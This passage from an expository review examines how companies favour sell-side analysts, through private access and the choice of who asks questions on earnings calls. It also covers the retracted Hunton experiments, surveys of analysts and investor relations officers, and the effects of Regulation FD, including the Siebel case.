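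Companies can also make a forecast accurate after the fact. Managers have some discretion over reported earnings, and Arthur Levitt, then chairman of the SEC, complained in 1998 that companies used it to meet or beat analysts' projections. If a company encourages analysts to forecast $1.98 and then arranges to report $1.99, analysts who followed that guidance will look well informed whether or not they knew anything about the business. This could explain part of Ke and Yu's result for the same year, in which the accurate analysts were those whose final forecasts were just below actual earnings.

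The results at brokers without banking business and the change after Regulation FD together make it likely that private contact with management helped some analysts forecast better. They are weaker evidence that managers gave or withheld that contact based on what an analyst had published. A researcher would need to observe which analysts managers turned away to establish that, and private phone calls leave no public record.

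## Earnings calls: who is allowed to ask, and who is shut out

Earnings calls are public, unlike private conversations with management. Most large US companies hold one every quarter, around the time they publish their results. Executives present the figures and then answer analysts' questions, and transcripts usually appear within hours. Transcripts name the analysts who asked questions, so researchers can compare them with analysts who covered the same company but did not ask any.

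### How a company chooses the questioners

Analysts sign in to a conference-call service, and at first they can only listen. The Thomson Reuters (2013) transcript of Amazon's first-quarter call opens with the operator telling participants that they are in "listen-only mode" until the presentation is over. Anyone who wants to ask a question signals the service.

*Playing Favorites* (Cohen, Lou and Malloy, 2013) describes how companies control the questions on earnings calls, based on information from InterCall, a firm that ran more than 85% of the quarterly calls of the 100 largest US companies. Many companies use software that lists everyone on the call, with their employers, and flags those who want to ask a question. The people watching this list typically include the chief executive or finance director, the head of investor relations, a lawyer and two or three other executives. They tell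 the operator over a private line which analyst to take and when, and the operator introduces that analyst. The company also decides when the questions end.

A company can therefore leave a critic in the queue without refusing her a question. The audience cannot see the queue, and neither InterCall nor the companies would give the researchers a list of who was in it. If an analyst said nothing on a call, an outsider can't tell whether the company ignored her or she had nothing to ask.

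### Higher ratings, more questions

On a typical US call, about four of the ten analysts who cover the company ask a question. Mayew (2008), in *Evidence of Management Discrimination Among Analysts during Earnings Conference Calls*, found that analysts with more favourable recommendations were more likely to ask one. Among analysts without prestige, those who downgraded the company became less likely to ask than those who changed their ratings in other ways. There was no such drop for prestigious analysts, perhaps because their clients would have noticed their absence.

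In a paper revised in 2016, Cohen and colleagues measured the effect in a much larger set of transcripts, which covered 91,878 calls in five countries, more than nine-tenths of them American. For each call, they averaged each analyst's recommendations on the company over the previous year. Analysts whose average was one step higher, for example "buy" instead of "hold", were about 6 percentage points more likely to ask a question. The overall chance of asking one was 38%.

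When Cohen and colleagues compared each analyst's calls with different companies in the same quarter, they found that the same person was more likely to speak on the calls of companies she rated highly. This suggests that the effect isn't simply due to optimists being more eager to talk. It was slightly larger in this comparison, at about 7 points, and it persisted when the researchers allowed for lasting ties between individual analysts and companies.

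An analyst's status mattered more than a one-step difference in rating. Other things being equal, a place on *Institutional Investor*'s All-American team raised an analyst's chance of getting to ask a question by 11 percentage points, and a banking tie between the analyst's employer and the company raised it by 4.

In the other four countries, a rating one step higher added 1.1 points in France, 1.7 in the United Kingdom, 2.3 in Canada and 2.4 in Japan. About a quarter of the analysts covering a company asked a question on these calls, so the effect was smaller than in the United States even relative to the share who asked.

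An analyst's tone on the call also seems to matter. In *Casting Conference Calls*, a later version of the same study, Cohen, Lou and Malloy counted positive and negative words in analysts' questions. Analysts who asked more positive questions were more likely to get another turn on later calls, and those who asked negative ones were less likely to. Word counts are a crude measure of how hard a question is, since an analyst can ask a hard question politely.

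Companies may have an innocent reason for some of this favouritism. An analyst who rates a share "buy" probably has more clients who own it, and executives may want to answer their shareholders' concerns first. Even then, analysts would still have a reason to avoid low ratings.

### What an analyst gains by asking

Mayew argued that an answer everyone on the call hears can still be worth most to the analyst who asked, because it adds to what she already knows. Suppose an analyst has learned from suppliers that a retailer is cutting its orders, and she asks about stock levels. If the finance director replies that they are "where we want them", most listeners will learn little, but she can infer that the cuts are deliberate.

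Cohen and colleagues found that an analyst's error in forecasting the next quarter's earnings was 5.4% smaller for companies that had taken her question than for other companies she covered. The average error was 0.52% of the share price, or about 10 cents on a $20 share, so the improvement was roughly half a cent.

Even that half-cent may come from the analyst's preparation rather than from the answer she got. An analyst who prepares carefully for a company's call is more likely both to have a question and to forecast well. Comparing each analyst with herself controls for general ability, but not for how much work she put into each company that quarter.

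Analysts have other reasons to want a turn. Several told Cohen and colleagues that their job required them to join the calls and, if possible, ask questions. One recalled that a lead analyst's failure to dial in had come up in that analyst's performance review. Clients can also hear who gets to question the chief executive, so asking a question advertises an analyst's access more widely than any private conversation.

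### Friendly calls before bad news

Sealed Air, which makes Bubble Wrap, held its first-quarter earnings call on 25 April 2007. Eleven analysts covered the company, but it took questions from only a few, all of whom had rated it particularly highly. They joked with the chief executive, and one complimented him on his use of the company's cash. They asked almost no difficult questions about the coming quarter.

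Three months later, Sealed Air's earnings fell short of forecasts. The company also reported negative cash flow after 20 consecutive positive quarters, and its shares fell 7% on the announcement. Cohen and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their theory that companies with bad news to hide "cast" their calls with friendly analysts. The transcript does not show whether any critic was waiting to ask about cash, or whether the executives already knew about the problem.

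To test the theory on all their calls, the researchers took the average rating of the analysts who asked questions and subtracted the average rating of those who stayed silent. If the askers averaged 4.5 on a five-step scale and the others 3.5, the gap was 1. The average gap on US calls was 0.15, and the gap was positive on 60% of them. If companies had ignored ratings, it should have been positive on about half.

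Shares of companies with large gaps did worse when the companies next announced results. Over the five days around an announcement, the average share returned 0.40% more than expected. When the gap on the previous call was one standard deviation larger (about 0.6 of a step), that excess return was about 0.16 percentage points lower. Prices did not recover over the following months, which suggests that investors had learned something lasting about the business. In the four other countries combined, the return was about half a percentage point lower if the analysts who asked questions on the previous call had been more favourable than those who stayed silent.

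Cohen and colleagues also calculated what an investor could have earned from this pattern. Each day, they sorted companies into five groups by the gap on the last call. Around the next announcement, the investor would have bought shares in the group with the smallest gaps, where the company had mostly called on its critics, and sold short the group with the largest. The strategy earned 1.29% a month before adjusting for risk and 1.49% after adjusting for five common risk factors, or roughly 15–18% a year. It required trading almost daily, so trading costs would have reduced the profit.

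About 38% of the profit came from companies that called on their critics and then did better than the middle group. Hiding bad news can't directly explain that part. Executives who expect a good quarter may be more willing to take questions from sceptics, in which case their choice of questioners reflects confidence as well as fear.

Companies with more reason to avoid awkward questions had only slightly larger gaps. The gap was about 20% larger, or 0.03 of a step, when a company had exactly met analysts' forecasts or beaten them by a cent, since an analyst might then ask how it had done so. When the gap on a call was one standard deviation larger, insiders were 3% more likely to be net sellers of the company's shares in the next quarter, and the company was 6% more likely to issue new shares. It was also more likely to restate its earnings later. Cohen and colleagues put that increase at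 32%, but their regression coefficients imply about 3%.

They estimate that 17–22% of companies cast their calls in a given quarter, which is probably much too high. They counted every call with a gap above 0.6, but some gaps that large would arise by chance. If companies ignored ratings and the gaps followed a bell curve around zero with the same spread, about 16% of calls would exceed 0.6. Over the whole period, 20% of US calls exceeded it, so favouritism may account for only about 4 of those 20 percentage points.

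### Do critics choose not to ask?

Critics may be missing from the transcripts because they did not want to speak. An analyst who has told clients to sell may have lost interest in the company, or may not want rivals to hear what worries her.

Cohen and colleagues tested whether the poor returns could be explained by critics choosing to stay silent. They looked at calls that ended with a phrase such as "There are no more questions in the queue", which made up 25–30% of the total. The company had apparently taken everyone who wanted to ask on these calls, so if critics' own silence were the explanation, the same pattern should appear there too.

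The link between the gap and the next announcement's return was much weaker on these calls. For each full step in the gap, that return was 0.35 percentage points lower after calls that did not end with such a phrase. After calls that did, it was only 0.13 points lower, which could easily be due to chance. The test also counts against the idea that the silent critics had simply been right about the company, since they should have been equally right when nobody was left in the queue.

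An operator might falsely announce that there are no more questions, because only the company's team can check. But this would put some staged calls in the wrong group and make the two groups look more alike, so it can't explain the difference between them. A more serious problem is that analysts who expect the company to ignore them may stop signalling that they want to ask a question. They would then be missing even from calls that ended with an empty queue, although the company's favouritism caused their silence.

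The test is also indirect, because it measures later returns rather than who spoke. A direct test would check whether a favourable rating still raised an analyst's chance of asking on the calls where the company took every question. If it did, at least part of the 6-point advantage would come from the analysts' own choices. For now, the best evidence that companies themselves discriminate is these returns together with Mayew's finding that analysts without prestige lost their turns after a downgrade.

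### Analysts who complained of freeze-outs

In spring 2013 Colin Gillis, an analyst at the brokerage BGC Partners who was sceptical of Amazon, complained to The Seattle Times that he was not getting a chance to ask questions on the company's calls. Cohen and colleagues cite the newspaper's report and describe him as "locked-out". They add that Amazon's next results, in July, missed analysts' forecasts for earnings and revenue.

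A single analyst's experience is hard to interpret. An analyst with a 38% chance of getting to ask a question on each call would go four calls in a row without asking one about 15% of the time by luck alone, and the chance is lower at a company followed by as many analysts as Amazon. If Amazon did exclude Gillis, the exclusion was not permanent. Amazon's (2014) transcript of its 23 October call lists him among the analysts, and Thomson Reuters, which produced the transcript, normally names only those who asked a question.

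Analysts had raised the issue with Congress a decade earlier. The Senate Banking Committee's *Accounting Reform and Investor Protection* (2003) lists Michael Mayo, a managing director at Prudential Securities, as a witness on 19 March 2002, during hearings prompted by Enron's collapse. Mayo suggested that analysts could be at a disadvantage in gathering information if management kept them off its conference calls. An opening statement at another Senate hearing on Enron that year, the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee's *The Watchdogs Didn't Bark*, similarly warned that a critical report could endanger an analyst's relationship with the company.

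These complaints show that analysts feared exclusion, but not how often it happened. Analysts who were shut out may keep quiet in order to get back on good terms with the company, and some who complain to a newspaper may have mistaken bad luck for punishment.

### Why Regulation FD permits it

Regulation FD restricts selective disclosure, but a company does not disclose selectively when it leaves a critic in the queue on a public earnings call, because she hears every answer at the same time as everyone else.

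A finance director who refuses a critical analyst's private call denies her information that her rivals may get. But if he keeps her from speaking on an earnings call, nobody hears the answer to her question, including investors who have never read her research.

Cohen and colleagues found that each additional quarter in which a company favoured bullish questioners was associated with a small loss of coverage the following year, averaging 0.12 analysts, or about one analyst for every eight companies. Those who left were mainly analysts who had not been speaking on the calls. Silent analysts tended to give lower ratings, so their departure would raise the company's average rating.

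## Experiments with analysts and what they say when asked

Forecasts and call transcripts record what analysts did, but not why. Researchers have studied analysts' motives by creating a motive in an experiment to see whether forecasts change, and by asking analysts directly in surveys. But a journal has retracted the experiment that dealt most directly with access to management.

### A retracted experiment

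In *Relationship Incentives and the Optimistic/Pessimistic Pattern in Analysts' Forecasts* (2008), Libby, Hunton and colleagues had 81 experienced sell-side analysts from two brokerage firms forecast a company's earnings from its past results and its management's guidance. The experiment compared forecasts made early and late in the quarter, and compared analysts who had a good relationship with management with analysts whose only incentive was to be accurate. The paper claimed that forecasts moved from too high to too low, as in the walk-down, and that this pattern was stronger when the analysts had a relationship to protect. It also claimed that the analysts knew they were doing this and expected better access in return.

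These results can't count as evidence because the journal retracted the article in September 2015, at the request of three of its four authors. The fourth, James Hunton, had gathered the data. His former employer, Bentley University, had found that he committed scientific misconduct in two other articles without his co-authors' knowledge. According to the *Retraction Statement* (2015), the other three concluded that they could not confirm that the data were valid. Hunton maintained through his lawyer that they were, but said nobody could verify them because the firm they came from no longer existed.

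Retraction Watch eventually counted 37 retractions for Hunton, including other experiments on analysts. *An assessment of the relation between analysts' earnings forecast accuracy, motivational incentives* (Hunton and McEwen, 1997) reported tracking the eye movements of 60 analysts. *When Do Analysts Adjust for Biases in Management Guidance?* (Tan, Libby and Hunton) was also retracted. Books and articles written before 2015 may cite this work as sound.

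The retraction doesn't show that the claimed effect is false. It leaves the question where the market data left it.

### What random assignment could settle

A sound version of the experiment would still be worth running. In these invented results, every analyst sees the same company and the same guidance, and the researcher draws lots to decide who has a relationship to protect:

| | Early forecast | Late forecast | Fall |
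|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy is the only goal | $1.03 | $1.00 | 3 cents |
| A good relationship is also at stake | $1.06 | $0.98 | 8 cents |

Forecasts fall by 3 cents even among analysts who only want to be accurate, perhaps because management's guidance becomes more cautious during the quarter. The other 5 cents must come from the relationship or from chance, since the two groups are otherwise the same on average.

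Market data don't allow this comparison. Ke and Yu, for example, could not fully rule out that the analysts who pleased managers were simply better at their work. Skilled analysts may also cover different companies, work for different brokers and hear different news. Assigning analysts to groups at random prevents systematic differences of this kind between the groups, including differences that nobody has thought to measure.

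However, such an experiment would test only whether analysts change their forecasts to please management, which is half of the exchange in Lim's model. To test whether managers reward them for it, a researcher would have to vary what analysts publish and observe how real companies respond.

It would also be hard to estimate the size of the effect in real forecasts from an experiment. A participant doesn't risk offending a finance director or losing a bonus, so the experiment could understate the effect. But if the instructions mention a good relationship, she may guess what the researcher expects, and the experiment could then overstate it.

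### Optimism without a motive

A Brigham Young University release describes an experiment in which more than 150 MBA students forecast a company's short-term earnings. The experiment involved no relationship with management, and the students had an incentive to be accurate. They all received the same information about the company's business and past earnings, but not its share price. Students who saw an earlier "buy" recommendation made more optimistic forecasts, and those who saw a "sell" made more pessimistic ones, although they did not consider the recommendation relevant. Glover, one of the researchers, described the bias as unintentional.

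If working analysts behave the same way, a bank that pressures an analyst to issue a "buy" rating may also lead her to make a higher earnings forecast that she sincerely believes. Rules against deliberate bias would not directly correct that forecast.

But this doesn't explain why Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that affiliated analysts' earnings forecasts were more pessimistic when their ratings were more optimistic. An analyst who unintentionally drifted towards her own rating would make more optimistic forecasts when her rating was more optimistic. The students' behaviour therefore makes deliberate bias a more likely explanation for the affiliated analysts' forecasts, though students without clients or careers at stake are an imperfect guide to professionals.

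### Chance and career motives in market data

Coincidences can sometimes stand in for random assignment. *Sharing names and information* (Even-Tov, Huang and colleagues, 2023) used nearly 200,000 annual earnings forecasts over more than 25 years to study analysts who shared a first name with a company's chief executive. These analysts forecast that company's earnings more accurately, which the paper attributes to chief executives telling them more in private.

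Sharing a name with someone probably doesn't make an analyst better at covering one particular company. Names vary with age and background, so some of these pairs may have had more in common than a name. Still, the study is better evidence of unequal disclosure than a comparison of favourable and unfavourable analysts, because analysts don't choose their names to please management. It suggests that managers favour some analysts for reasons unrelated to what those analysts publish, so it can't show that managers punish criticism.

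Horton, Serafeim and Wu (2015), in *Career Concerns of Banking Analysts*, compared forecasts by the same analysts for different companies. When a bank was a possible future employer, the analysts who covered it were relatively optimistic early in the year and pessimistic later. They did not show this pattern for companies unlikely to hire them. An analyst's general skill or temperament can't explain the difference, but it could arise if banks' earnings follow a different course from other companies' earnings. The result resembles the one Libby and colleagues claimed, but here the reward is a job rather than information.

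Pressure to please one company can also make analysts pessimistic about another. Nanyang Technological University in Singapore (NTU, 2025) summarised research which found that analysts made more pessimistic forecasts for competitors of their employers' banking clients. The effect was 41.5% as large for less important clients as for more important ones. The researchers expected more of this pessimism when a competitor's future was uncertain, because its managers would be less likely to detect the analyst's motive and penalise her.

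This complicates the comparison of affiliated and unaffiliated analysts. An analyst with no banking tie to a company may work for a bank that serves the company's rival, which makes her forecast a poor benchmark. Part of the gap between the two groups could come from pessimism among such analysts rather than optimism among affiliated ones.

### What analysts say about access

*Inside the “Black Box” of Sell‐Side Financial Analysts* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2015) is the published version of the survey, first circulated in 2013, in which analysts ranked industry knowledge and broker votes as the main influences on their pay. It covers 365 analysts, 10.9% of those invited, and 18 follow-up interviews.

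Analysts rated private communication with management as more useful for their forecasts and recommendations than their own primary research, a company's recent earnings or its latest annual and quarterly reports. This supports Lim's assumption that analysts have something valuable to lose. They gave these ratings well after Regulation FD took effect, so the rule had not made private conversations worthless to them. An analyst can learn from a conversation that contains no important news, for example by asking how two published figures fit together.

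*The activities of buy-side analysts and the determinants of their stock recommendations* (Brown, Call and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 344 buy-side analysts at 181 investment firms. The analysts said annual and quarterly reports were more useful than earnings calls or management's earnings guidance. This is consistent with the sell-side answers, because earnings calls and published guidance are available to everyone, unlike private conversations.

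The sell-side analysts also said that a forecast or recommendation well below the consensus often increased their credibility with investing clients. This fits Ke and Yu's evidence on careers but seems to conflict with Hong and Kubik's finding that optimists did better.

Both could be true, because clients and companies want different things. A fund manager may admire an analyst for a warning that loses her the finance director's goodwill. Whether the credibility she gained outweighed the access she lost would depend on how much her clients relied on her for meetings with the company. Analysts may also remember the bold calls that proved right more readily than those that proved wrong.

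### What the gatekeepers say

Investor relations officers handle a company's dealings with analysts and investors and often decide who gets to speak to its senior executives. For *Managing the Narrative* (2018), Brown, Call and colleagues e-mailed a survey to 4,213 addresses at US companies in September 2016. They received 610 complete replies (14.5%) and also interviewed 14 officers.

More than 80% of the companies routinely held private "call-backs" with analysts and institutional investors after the public earnings call. About 40% of the officers also considered private calls held after the results were released but before the public call at least somewhat important. An analyst who never appears in a transcript may therefore have spoken to the company the same day, while one who asks a question in public may get no call-back. Cohen and colleagues measured only the public part of this access.

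The officers said they were more likely to give access to senior management to an analyst who had covered the company for a long time than to a member of *Institutional Investor*'s All-American team. In the transcripts, however, All-Americans were much more likely than other analysts to ask a question. Both findings can be true, since many All-Americans have presumably covered their companies for years, and a company may have different reasons for taking a public question than for arranging a private meeting.

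Rewarding long coverage may favour friendly analysts, even though the criterion seems neutral. Cohen and colleagues measured a loss of coverage that suggests critics give up after companies ignore them. If so, the analysts with the longest records will include fewer critics, and a company that sincerely rewards long coverage could still talk mostly to analysts who like the company.

Most officers said that analysts provided an important service by telling them what questions to expect on the call. Companies write scripts, prepare answers and rehearse. In interviews, officers described institutional investors who texted questions to analysts during the call to avoid revealing their own thinking, and analysts who then asked those questions as if they were their own. A hostile or friendly question in a transcript therefore does not always reflect the analyst's own opinion, which weakens the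 evidence from counting positive and negative words.

According to the survey, investors also appear to play a part in the walk-down. Earlier studies of forecasts had mainly considered managers and analysts. Investors who already own a share have an interest in a forecast the company can beat.

### How far to trust the answers

A low response rate creates much more uncertainty than sampling error does. With 610 replies, the margin of sampling error on an answer of 80% is about 3 percentage points, but roughly 85% of the people contacted did not reply. If 80% of the respondents' companies held call-backs, the true figure for everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 12%, if none of the other companies did, to about 97%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but a larger sample with the same response rate would not narrow that range.

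The analysts who replied may also differ from those who did not. An analyst who had lost access might welcome a chance to complain, or might already have left the profession and never received the survey. These two effects would bias the results in opposite directions, and the number of replies does not show which bias is larger.

Officers and analysts also have reasons not to answer some questions candidly. Officers have little reason to hide that they rehearse earnings calls, and analysts can safely say they value conversations with management. It is much harder for an officer to admit ignoring critics, or for an analyst to admit raising a forecast to keep a finance director friendly. Brown and colleagues found that companies remained cautious about violating Regulation FD, which gives officers another reason to describe their choices in neutral terms.

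The surveys are therefore more reliable on how access works and how much analysts value it than on what analysts do to keep it. Even on value, they show only relative importance. An officer's rating of 5 for private calls, on a scale from 0 to 6, doesn't show how many cents such a call takes off an analyst's forecast error. Records of who met the executives would better test whether companies follow the criteria their officers describe.

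## Before and after Regulation FD

On 23 October 2000, Regulation FD banned companies in the United States from giving analysts private information. If analysts flatter companies to obtain such information, the ban should have weakened their reason to flatter. Researchers have compared analysts' work before and after that date.

In *Selective Disclosure and Insider Trading* (2000), the release that adopted Regulation FD, the SEC said analysts might feel pressured to report favourably to keep receiving private information. It also cited reports that companies had excluded critical analysts from calls and meetings to which they invited others. But its main concern was fairness to investors who heard important news later than the professionals did. The SEC received nearly 6,000 comment letters on its proposal, most of them from individual investors, almost all of whom supported it.

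### What the rule requires

Regulation FD applies to companies that have securities registered with the SEC or must file reports with it, but not to most foreign companies. According to *Definitions* in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, a company is responsible for what its directors, executives and investor-relations staff say. It is also responsible for what any other employee or agent says if they regularly talk to shareholders or market professionals.

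eCFR's *General rule regarding selective disclosure* requires a company to publicly disclose any material non-public information it gives to brokers (including their analysts), investment advisers, large money managers, investment funds, or shareholders who are likely to trade on it. The SEC first proposed covering disclosures to everyone outside the company, but narrowed the rule to avoid interfering with conversations with customers, suppliers, journalists or government agencies.

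Information is "material" if a reasonable shareholder would probably consider it important in deciding whether to invest. The SEC took this definition from court decisions and refused to replace it with a fixed list, though it named seven kinds of news that companies should check carefully, starting with earnings. It warned that an official probably breaks the rule by privately telling an analyst, directly or through a clear hint, that earnings will be higher than, lower than or even the same as analysts' forecasts.

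Companies may still privately disclose facts that are not material. A retailer's finance director might tell an analyst which stores closed for refurbishment. Most investors would learn little from this, but an analyst who had counted customers at the other stores could use it to estimate sales. The SEC calls such a combination of facts a "mosaic" and did not want to discourage it. But a company may not split a material fact into pieces that seem immaterial and disclose them one by one.

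The deadline for telling the public depends on what the speaker knew. If he knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the information was material and non-public, the company must publish it at the same time. If he disclosed it by mistake, the company must publish it promptly after a senior official learns of the mistake, which means within 24 hours or before the New York Stock Exchange next opens, whichever is later. A company that discovers a mistake on Friday evening therefore has until Monday morning. It can publish by filing a form with the SEC or by another method that reaches the public broadly, such as a press release.

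Only the SEC can enforce the rule, because a breach of Regulation FD does not by itself give investors grounds to sue. The SEC has to show that the official knew, or was reckless in not knowing, that the information was material, so a company is not liable for an honest mistake in a close case.

### Who may still receive private information

A company may share material information with people who owe it a duty of trust, such as its lawyers and accountants, and with anyone who expressly agrees to keep it confidential. Most communications made as part of a registered share offering are also exempt. The confidentiality exemption is of little use to sell-side analysts, because their job is to tell clients what they have learned.

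Credit-rating agencies, which assess whether borrowers will repay their debts, originally had their own exemption from Regulation FD. The SEC reasoned that they published their ratings for everyone, and it knew of no case in which one had been involved in selective disclosure. In the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, Congress ordered the SEC to remove the exemption. The SEC's *Removal from Regulation FD of the Exemption for Credit Rating Agencies* (2010) did so from 4 October but kept the confidentiality exemption. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2010) told companies that they need not change how they dealt with registered agencies, because the rule did not cover disclosures to them anyway.

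Regulation FD lets a company meet analysts who praise it and refuse to meet those who don't, as long as it gives the analysts it meets no material information that isn't public. The rule was supposed to help critics indirectly, by making the private conversations they missed less valuable. It doesn't require equal access, which limits its use as a model for access to AI systems.

### Less private information in analysts' reports

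Analysts said these conversations did change. *Who is Afraid of Reg FD?* (Agrawal and Chadha, 2002) describes a 2001 survey by the analysts' professional association. About 90% of sell-side analysts said they had regularly interviewed top managers individually before the rule, and about 70% reported fewer of these interviews afterwards. Earnings guidance had become harder to get for 80% and easier for 7%. Analysts had lobbied against the rule, so they had some reason to exaggerate the damage.

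Share prices provide evidence that doesn't depend on analysts' word. If reports contain less private information, prices should move less when analysts publish them. Gintschel and Markov (2003), in *The Effectiveness of Regulation FD*, tested this on earnings forecasts and recommendations from the year before the rule and the year after it. According to the later version of the paper, the price movement associated with each, whether up or down, was 28% smaller after the rule, so a 1% movement before the rule would be about 0.7% after it.

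Investors may also have reacted less because they had lost faith in analysts after the internet boom. But the reaction shrank most for the kinds of brokers and shares that Gintschel and Markov associated with selective disclosure before the rule. A loss of faith would not obviously produce that pattern unless it was greatest for the analysts who had been closest to management.

Personal connections also became less valuable. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2010), in *Sell-Side School Ties*, tested whether analysts' recommendations performed better at companies where the analyst shared an educational background with a senior officer. Before Regulation FD, the shares analysts recommended at these companies earned 9.36 percentage points a year more than the shares they recommended at other companies. After it, the advantage was close to zero. In the United Kingdom, which did not change its rules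 on selective disclosure, the advantage was large both before and after.

The British comparison makes this some of the best evidence that the rule worked. British shares also fell after 2000, so the crash can't easily explain why the advantage disappeared only in the United States. The American reforms of 2002 and 2003 might explain it, but they targeted bankers' influence, and there is no obvious reason they would have hurt analysts with old school ties in particular. The result also fits Chen and Matsumoto's finding that favourable analysts lost their forecasting advantage after the rule.

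### Did analysts do more of their own research?

Mohanram and Sunder (2006), in *How Has Regulation FD Affected the Operations of Financial Analysts?*, found that after Regulation FD, analysts put more effort into discovering information that other analysts did not have. The researchers could not observe this effort, so they inferred it from the analysts' forecasts, using a model that Barron, Kim and colleagues published in 1998.

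In the model, every analyst combines information that all the analysts share with information of her own. Let h be the precision of the shared information and s the precision of her own, where precision is the inverse of variance, so that a higher number means better information. Then:

- expected squared error of one analyst's forecast = 1 ÷ (h + s)
- variance between analysts' forecasts = s ÷ (h + s)²

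A researcher who measures both the errors and the disagreement can solve for h and s. Both measurements are necessary, as this invented example shows (errors in squared cents):

| | Shared precision, h | Own precision, s | Squared error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 0.008 | 0.002 | 100 | 20 |
| Company says less, analysts do no extra work | 0.005 | 0.002 | 143 | 41 |
| Company says less, analysts do more work | 0.005 | 0.004 | 111 | 49 |

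Disagreement more than doubles in both cases after the rule. When the company says less, analysts rely more on what they each know, so their forecasts diverge even if nobody has done more work. More disagreement alone is therefore poor evidence of more research or more independent thinking.

The model assumes that analysts publish their honest best estimates, which is the assumption in doubt. If analysts had been adding optimism to please management and stopped at different times, their forecasts would also have moved apart. But Mohanram and Sunder have other evidence that does not depend on the model. Individual analysts dropped some companies that many others followed and took up companies with less coverage, where original research would be most valuable because fewer rivals are doing it.

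In *Savvy Financial Analysts Have Adapted to Regulation Fair Disclosure*, an article from Northwestern University's business school, one of the researchers told Caley that analysts who get their information from companies can become a marketing tool for those companies. The researcher thought Regulation FD had led to "more diverse and better analyzed views."

### Less accurate forecasts and the cost to small companies

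Critics of Regulation FD had predicted a "chilling effect", in which companies afraid of breaking the rule would say less. Agrawal and Chadha compared analysts' forecasts for the first three quarters after the rule with those for the same quarters in the previous three to five years, and found some support for this prediction. Forecasts became less accurate and analysts disagreed more. Accuracy fell most for companies that were small, covered by few analysts, losing money, or in technology or consumer services.

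The same study ranked analysts by accuracy and found that the rankings became somewhat more stable from year to year after the ban. This would be expected if companies had shifted their favour from one analyst to another, because private information would have given weaker analysts temporary advantages. If companies had always favoured the best analysts, the ban should have left the stability of the rankings unchanged, and if they had always favoured inferior ones, it should have disrupted the rankings. Favour would have shifted if companies withdrew information from analysts who criticised them, but also if they changed favourites for unrelated reasons.

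Agrawal, Chadha and Chen published a longer version of the work in 2006. A 2005 draft covered March 1995 to June 2004, according to LeCompte, who summarises research for investors. Forecasts were still less accurate and more dispersed in the longer sample, so the decline was not just due to analysts and companies needing a few months to adjust.

Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang (2003) found no reliable change in the accuracy of analysts' forecasts or in how much analysts disagreed. After the regulation, companies published many more forward-looking statements about their earnings, and share prices before an earnings announcement were closer to the prices after it. Investors as a whole therefore seemed at least as well informed as before. This can be true even if analysts forecast less accurately, because investors can also learn directly from companies.

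Bailey, Li and colleagues (2003) found that companies published more after Regulation FD, but only about the current quarter. Analysts disagreed more than before and had particular trouble with forecasts beyond that quarter, which suggests that some information about later periods was lost. An executive who used to discuss next year's plans with an analyst over the phone might well hesitate to put the same remarks in a press release, where competitors would read them and shareholders might sue if they proved wrong.

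Small companies appear to have had the most trouble replacing private conversations. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira concluded in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital* (2004, published 2007) that analysts shifted their attention away from small companies, whose cost of raising money rose. A large company's webcast will attract an audience, but a small company may have depended on one or two analysts to explain its business to investors.

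This seems to conflict with Mohanram and Sunder's finding that analysts moved towards companies with less coverage. Both findings could be true if analysts left the most heavily covered companies for moderately covered ones and also dropped the smallest. The studies also used different measures, company size and the number of analysts following a company, which are related but not the same.

Koch, Lefanowicz and Robinson (2013) concluded in *Regulation FD*, a review of the research, that the average company's investors did not appear to be worse informed, but that less information was available about small or high-technology companies. They also found that private access to management still gave some analysts and investors non-material information for their mosaics.

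Most of these studies measure price reactions, errors and disagreement, so they don't directly test Lim's prediction that forecast bias should disappear. Hovakimian and Saenyasiri did measure bias and found that it fell only modestly after Regulation FD compared with its fall after the Global Settlement.

### Other changes at the same time

US technology shares began to collapse in March 2000, seven months before the rule took effect, and the economy was in recession for much of 2001. Earnings become harder to predict in a recession, so forecasts would have become less accurate and more dispersed even without the rule. Agrawal and Chadha tested for this and concluded that the recession did not explain the whole decline. The concern remains serious for technology companies, which had the worst crash and some of the largest effects in the study.

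Comparisons of share-price volatility have the same problem. In a companion paper, Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang found that prices were generally more volatile in the last quarter of 2000 than in the last quarter of 1999. Critics of the regulation had predicted this because they expected news to arrive in occasional large announcements. But the market was near the peak of a boom in late 1999 and in the middle of a crash in late 2000.

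By April 2001, US stock exchanges had also switched from quoting prices in fractions of a dollar, usually sixteenths (6.25 cents), to quoting them in single cents. Finer price steps change the measured size of small movements, which affects any study comparing price reactions before and after Regulation FD. After allowing for this switch, Bailey and colleagues found no significant change in volatility around earnings announcements.

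The scandals over analysts' conflicts soon followed. Gintschel and Markov's data end in October 2001, before Spitzer published Merrill Lynch's e-mails, but the SEC had already begun publicly criticising large firms that summer. A longer sample dilutes the effect of the crash but includes the reforms of 2002 and 2003, so no choice of dates avoids both problems.

Companies may also have changed their behaviour before the rule took effect. The SEC's chairman, Levitt, criticised selective disclosure in speeches in 1998, and the agency proposed the rule in December 1999. If companies had already become more careful by then, comparing 1999–2000 with 2000–01 would understate the rule's effect. Agrawal and Chadha therefore repeated their tests with pre-1998 data as the baseline and got similar results.

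### The Siebel case

The SEC's failed lawsuit against Siebel Systems, a software company, later provided a cleaner test. The agency had sued over a senior executive's remarks at private meetings with investors. According to *Implicit Communication and Enforcement of Corporate Disclosure Regulation*, an early version of a study of the case, the remarks were optimistic, while the company's public statements had been negative in tone. On 1 September 2005 a federal judge dismissed the case, the first that the SEC had taken to court under Regulation FD. He objected to the agency's close scrutiny of the executive's exact words and held that companies did not have to repeat their public statements verbatim in private.

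The rule's wording stayed the same, but executives now had less reason to fear it. In *Managers' Private Communications with Analysts*, Ali, Durney and colleagues (2025) compared price reactions to analysts' forecasts and recommendations in the year before the decision and the year after it. The average reaction grew by 0.09 percentage points a day, while the same companies' public announcements moved prices by 0.76%.

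The crash, decimal pricing and the 2003 settlement all came well before this. To check for other explanations, Ali and colleagues looked at foreign companies whose shares trade in the United States but which are exempt from Regulation FD. Reactions to reports on these companies did not increase significantly, and the change for American companies differed significantly from the change for foreign ones. The researchers also looked for similar increases around January 2005 and May 2006, when nothing relevant had happened, and found none.

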